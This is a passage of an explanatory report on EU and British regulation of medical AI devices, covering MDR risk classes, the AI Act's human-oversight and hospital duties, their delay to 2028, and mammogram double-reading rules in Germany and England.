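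The FDA does not appear to have published draft guidance since. Covington warns that guidance could take months or years. The agency issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, several years before the main guidance. Until then, a company with a generative device has to use the same routes as other companies and state in its intended use who will check the output.

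## What do European and British rules require?

In the United States, whether a doctor must check a medical AI's output depends mostly on the manufacturer's intended use. European law also starts with the intended use, but adds requirements for human oversight. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) governs the product's safety, and from 2 August 2028 the AI Act will require manufacturers and hospitals to enable people to oversee medical devices that use AI. Even if a product satisfies both laws, a hospital may still be barred from using it without a doctor, because national health systems have their own rules about who reads a scan.

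### Classes based on harm

Under Rule 11 of the MDR, the class of diagnostic software depends on the harm that could follow from a decision based on its output:

| Class | What a decision based on the output could cause |
| --- | --- |
| III | Death or irreversible damage to health |
| IIb | A serious decline in health, or surgery |
| IIa | Lesser harm |
| I | Nothing of this kind, because the software doesn't inform diagnosis or treatment |

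The manufacturer proposes the class, which isn't always obvious. A missed hip fracture usually leads to late surgery and a serious decline in health, which suggests Class IIb, but some frail patients die after such a delay, which suggests Class III.

For software in Class IIa or above, a notified body must assess the manufacturer's quality system and its technical and clinical evidence. Notified bodies are certifiers, many of them private companies, that national authorities designate and supervise. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Manufacturers normally certify Class I software themselves.

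Outsiders see less of the evidence for medical devices in the EU than in the United States. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for Class III and implantable devices, so the evidence behind a Class IIb product such as ChestLink can stay private.

After release, the manufacturer has to keep collecting data on how the device performs. It must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. As in the American system, missed cancers may go unreported.

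### Which devices count as high-risk AI

The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, answered common questions about the two laws in a joint document with the EU's AI board. According to MDCG (2025), device law does "not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems", and the AI Act fills that gap. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess it. That covers everything in Classes IIa, IIb and III, and so nearly all software that interprets medical images. (The document isn't legally binding.)

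Class I software falls outside this definition, and so do devices that hospitals build for their own use. If a European hospital trained its own fracture detector and used it only on its own patients, Article 14 wouldn't apply, although the software could fail in the same ways as a commercial product.

A manufacturer can't avoid the high-risk label by promising that a doctor will check the output. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission says in draft guidelines from May 2026 that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so it doesn't affect the classification. Under the FDA's discussion paper, by contrast, a clinician's supervision would lower the risk assigned to a product.

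### Article 14, duty by duty

Article 14 is addressed to the manufacturer, who has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, each "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies. For the Adelaide hip system, this would presumably include knowing that its sensitivity fell to 75% at Stanford. A manufacturer can disclose only the limits it knows about, so this duty is worth more if someone has audited the system.
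2. Remain aware of automation bias. The manufacturer doesn't have to show that overseers resist it, or measure how many of the system's errors they catch. In the experiments on automation bias, even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, so awareness alone may not achieve much.
3. Interpret the output correctly. At Stanford, someone would have needed to know that the hip system's scores weren't probabilities.
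4. Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. For software that reads X-rays, a safe state means that the images go back to radiologists, which works only if the hospital still has enough of them.

The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The manufacturer can build them into the software, specify them for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

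### Does a person have to check every case?

Many people read Article 14 as requiring a human to review each decision. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) discussed an early draft in terms of a "human in the loop", and criticised the draft for putting little emphasis on the overseers' own responsibilities. The fourth duty best supports this reading, because an overseer must be able to override the output in any particular situation and can't do that without seeing it.

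The other reading, that people have to oversee the system as a whole, fits the wording of Article 14 better. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the article forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The legislators could have required case-by-case checks for other systems too, but they did so only for biometrics. Article 14 also adjusts oversight to a system's "level of autonomy", which would be strange if a person had to approve every output. And it mentions automation bias "in particular" for systems that inform human decisions, which implies that some high-risk systems don't inform human decisions.

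*Recital 73* in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, likewise states that people should be able to oversee how a system functions and make sure its effects "are addressed over the system's lifecycle". MDCG repeats this for medical devices and doesn't mention a check on each patient.

Under the second interpretation, a screening site could comply by tracking the software's results and returning to full human reading when something looks wrong. But that might not be adequate monitoring for software that clears patients alone, because the site could overlook disease that the software consistently misses. A regulator could reasonably insist that radiologists re-read a sample of the cleared images.

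No court can have settled this for medical devices, because the duty doesn't apply to them yet. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A false "normal" can affect a patient, but it is unclear whether a normal result counts as a decision under the regulation.

### What hospitals will have to do

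A hospital that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer", with duties of its own. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists them. The main ones for a hospital are as follows:

- Use the system according to its instructions. If these require a radiologist to read every image, the hospital can't let the software report alone.
- Assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Someone who can see that the software is wrong but isn't allowed to overrule it wouldn't qualify.
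- Make sure that the input data is relevant and representative, as far as the hospital controls it. This could cover a scanner that the manufacturer never tested.
- Monitor the system, and suspend it if following the instructions may put patients at risk. The hospital must also tell the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities.
- Report serious incidents immediately, first to the manufacturer.
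- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for screening. A woman in Germany might find a lump 18 months after the software cleared her mammogram, and by then the hospital could have deleted the software's logs. But Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires hospitals to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that a screening programme has to keep them at least until the next screen.

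Logs also matter when a doctor does check the output. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum that the Commission hosts, describes a hypothetical clinician who overrides a confident recommendation. Six months later, the hospital would need more than a record that somebody clicked "approve" to show what the clinician saw, what the confidence score was and which version of the model produced it.

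Article 26 of the EU AI Act gives patients no right to be told that AI helped to read their scan. Its duty to inform people applies to uses listed in Annex III, whereas most medical AI counts as high-risk through device law. National law or a hospital's own policy may still require that patients be told.

Since February 2025, organisations that use AI have also had to address their staff's "AI literacy", meaning their ability to use AI knowledgeably. The EU weakened this duty in July 2026, so hospitals must now take measures to support literacy but don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

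### How the date moved to August 2028

These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards weren't ready. It wanted flexible dates, so the duties could start earlier if the standards were ready sooner. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which they hoped would be clearer, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026).

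The provisional deal that negotiators reached on 7 May 2026 is now law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval later that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports.

| Date | What happens |
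| --- | --- |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law can replace parts of the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 start to apply to medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities have to comply |

Many products will be exempt for longer, because a manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Hospitals that use the model are exempt too. A private hospital could therefore still be using a 2027 fracture detector in 2035 with no duties under Article 14 or 26. It is unclear whether public hospitals count as public authorities, in which case the 2030 deadline would apply.

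The exemption may also discourage improvements. A manufacturer that redesigns its network to work better on a new scanner might have to make the whole product comply with the Act, while a competitor that keeps an older design would not.

### Should device law govern alone?

Industry groups such as MedTech Europe wanted the AI requirements to apply to medical devices only through device law, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Parliament agreed and proposed moving the MDR from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. Most of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26, doesn't apply directly to products in Section B. The May agreement kept the MDR in Section A, so manufacturers have to comply with both the Act and the MDR.

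Machinery did move to Section B. In return, the Commission must write matching requirements for high-risk AI into machinery law by August 2028. Moving medical devices could therefore still preserve human oversight, depending on what was added to the MDR.

The manufacturers have a fair complaint about duplicated paperwork, but the AI Act already reduces it by letting them keep a single set of technical documents and include the Act's risk management in the system they already run for the MDR. Device law mainly regulates manufacturers, which is the stronger objection to relying on it. If Article 26 no longer applied, hospitals would no longer have most of their specific duties to monitor AI and train the people who oversee it, unless a revised MDR added them.

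The May agreement also included a compromise that lets the Commission limit certain requirements, including Article 14, where device law protects people at least as well. The Commission can't limit Article 26 this way. Article 14 may be hard to limit, because MDCG lists human oversight as one of the things manufacturers must add to the quality systems they already have under device law.

The dispute has since moved to the revision of the MDR. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission's December 2025 proposal would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

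The member states adopted their own position on 8 December. TÜV-Verband, the German association of inspection companies, welcomed parts of it in *Medizinprodukte* but warned of fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Some of its members are notified bodies that earn money from those checks, so it has an interest in keeping them. The concern is still reasonable, because a device's obligations under both laws depend on its class. If the revision moved some diagnostic software down to Class I, that software would lose both its independent assessment and its high-risk status.

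### Device rules in Britain

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives. The AI Act and the MDR don't bind hospitals there. Under the 2002 regulations, a lot of software falls into the lowest class, and its manufacturer can certify it without an outside assessment. The MHRA has said it wants to move much of this software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts many devices with a European certificate, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

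Since June 2025, new regulations have required manufacturers to collect data more actively on their devices in use and to report serious incidents faster. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme where companies work with it on problems that existing rules handle badly, such as how to monitor a model after release. In September 2025 the agency set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare to advise it on a new framework.

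The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), by contrast, advises the NHS on whether a product is worth using, and it can recommend one conditionally while hospitals collect more evidence. In January 2025 it conditionally recommended four products, including RBfracture, that detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care. A health professional still looks at every image. In 2023 NICE had called for more research on software that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays, and advised hospitals already using it to continue only with an evaluation in place and a clinician reviewing the images.

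NICE has also conditionally recommended DERM, the skin cancer software meant to clear harmless lesions without a dermatologist. The NHS can use it for three years while more evidence is gathered. A conditional recommendation suits software whose performance may vary between hospitals, provided that somebody collects the data and NICE withdraws its support if the results are poor.

### A certificate to sell isn't permission to use

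A certificate under the MDR allows a company to sell a device for a stated purpose, but it doesn't require hospitals to buy the device or screening programmes to change their procedures. The MDR expressly leaves the organisation and delivery of health care to national law, and Article 26 of the AI Act leaves hospitals' other legal duties in place.

Vara's certificate for clearing normal mammograms shows the gap:

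| | Germany | England |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must read a screening mammogram? | Two doctors, independently | Two human readers |
| Who could change the screening rule? | The Federal Joint Committee, which sets the terms of publicly insured care | Ministers, with advice from the UK National Screening Committee |

Radiation law adds another obstacle. An EU directive on radiation protection makes a practitioner clinically responsible for every medical exposure, including evaluating the result. Germany also forbids X-raying healthy people to look for disease unless a federal regulation permits it, as one does for mammography. British regulations from 2017 require hospitals to record a clinical evaluation of each exposure, and Nash and colleagues interpret the current rules as requiring a person to sign the report. These rules don't apply to photographs of the eye or skin, which don't use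 radiation.

Changing the English double-reading rule would have drawbacks as well as benefits. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, where Google's AI replaced the second reader, human readings before arbitration fell by 46%, from 249,916 to 133,943, but arbitration readings rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. The readers' total time fell by about a third. That may help less than it seems to, because some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so the extra arbitration would fall to a smaller group.

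The two human readers found 40 cancers that the human-AI pair missed, 35 of them high-risk. The human-AI pair found 231 that the two humans missed, 215 of them high-risk. On those figures, the current rule leads to more missed cancers than it prevents, although the study used old mammograms and couldn't show how readers would behave with an AI partner.

Changing the rule wouldn't be enough. The screening programme's computer system required a reason for each recall, which the AI doesn't provide. The AI also can't process every mammogram, so each service would still need a second person to read the rest.
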